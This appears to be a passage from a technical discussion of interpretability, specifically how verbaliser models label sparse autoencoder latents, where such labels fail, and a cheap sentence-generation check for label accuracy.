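Like other explainers, verbalisers write fluent labels even when a latent has no clear meaning. In Pepper and colleagues' adapters, the vector b is the same for every latent and accounts for about 85% of the improvement from training. When they applied the adapter to a vector of zeros, the model still produced a generic description.

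The *SAEVerbalizer* team checked 200 random latents in one Gemma 3 27B dictionary by hand and found no coherent pattern in the top-activating texts for 155 of them. Only 23 had both a coherent pattern and an accurate Neuronpedia label. The team removed latents that failed this check from its training and test data, so its agreement scores don't show what the verbaliser writes for them.

The direction also doesn't fully determine when the latent activates. That depends on the encoder's weights and offset, which most verbalisers don't receive. A label can therefore describe the direction well but be wrong about which texts activate the latent or how strong the match has to be.

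One way to check a label without collecting contexts is to have a language model write ten sentences from it, and then run those sentences through the subject model. With Haiku and Gemma 2 9B, this would cost about $200 per million latents, a tenth of the price of detection on 100 contexts. The check exposes labels that are wrong or too broad, because many of their sentences will not activate the latent, but it misses labels that are too narrow. If a verbaliser labelled the latent for delays "late trains", all ten sentences could activate it, and the check would not show that cancelled flights and lost parcels activate it too.

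The team needs real activating contexts to find those, so it still has to do the collection run. Skipping the run would save little for common latents. It would save more for very rare ones, but the team would have no natural examples to check the labels against.
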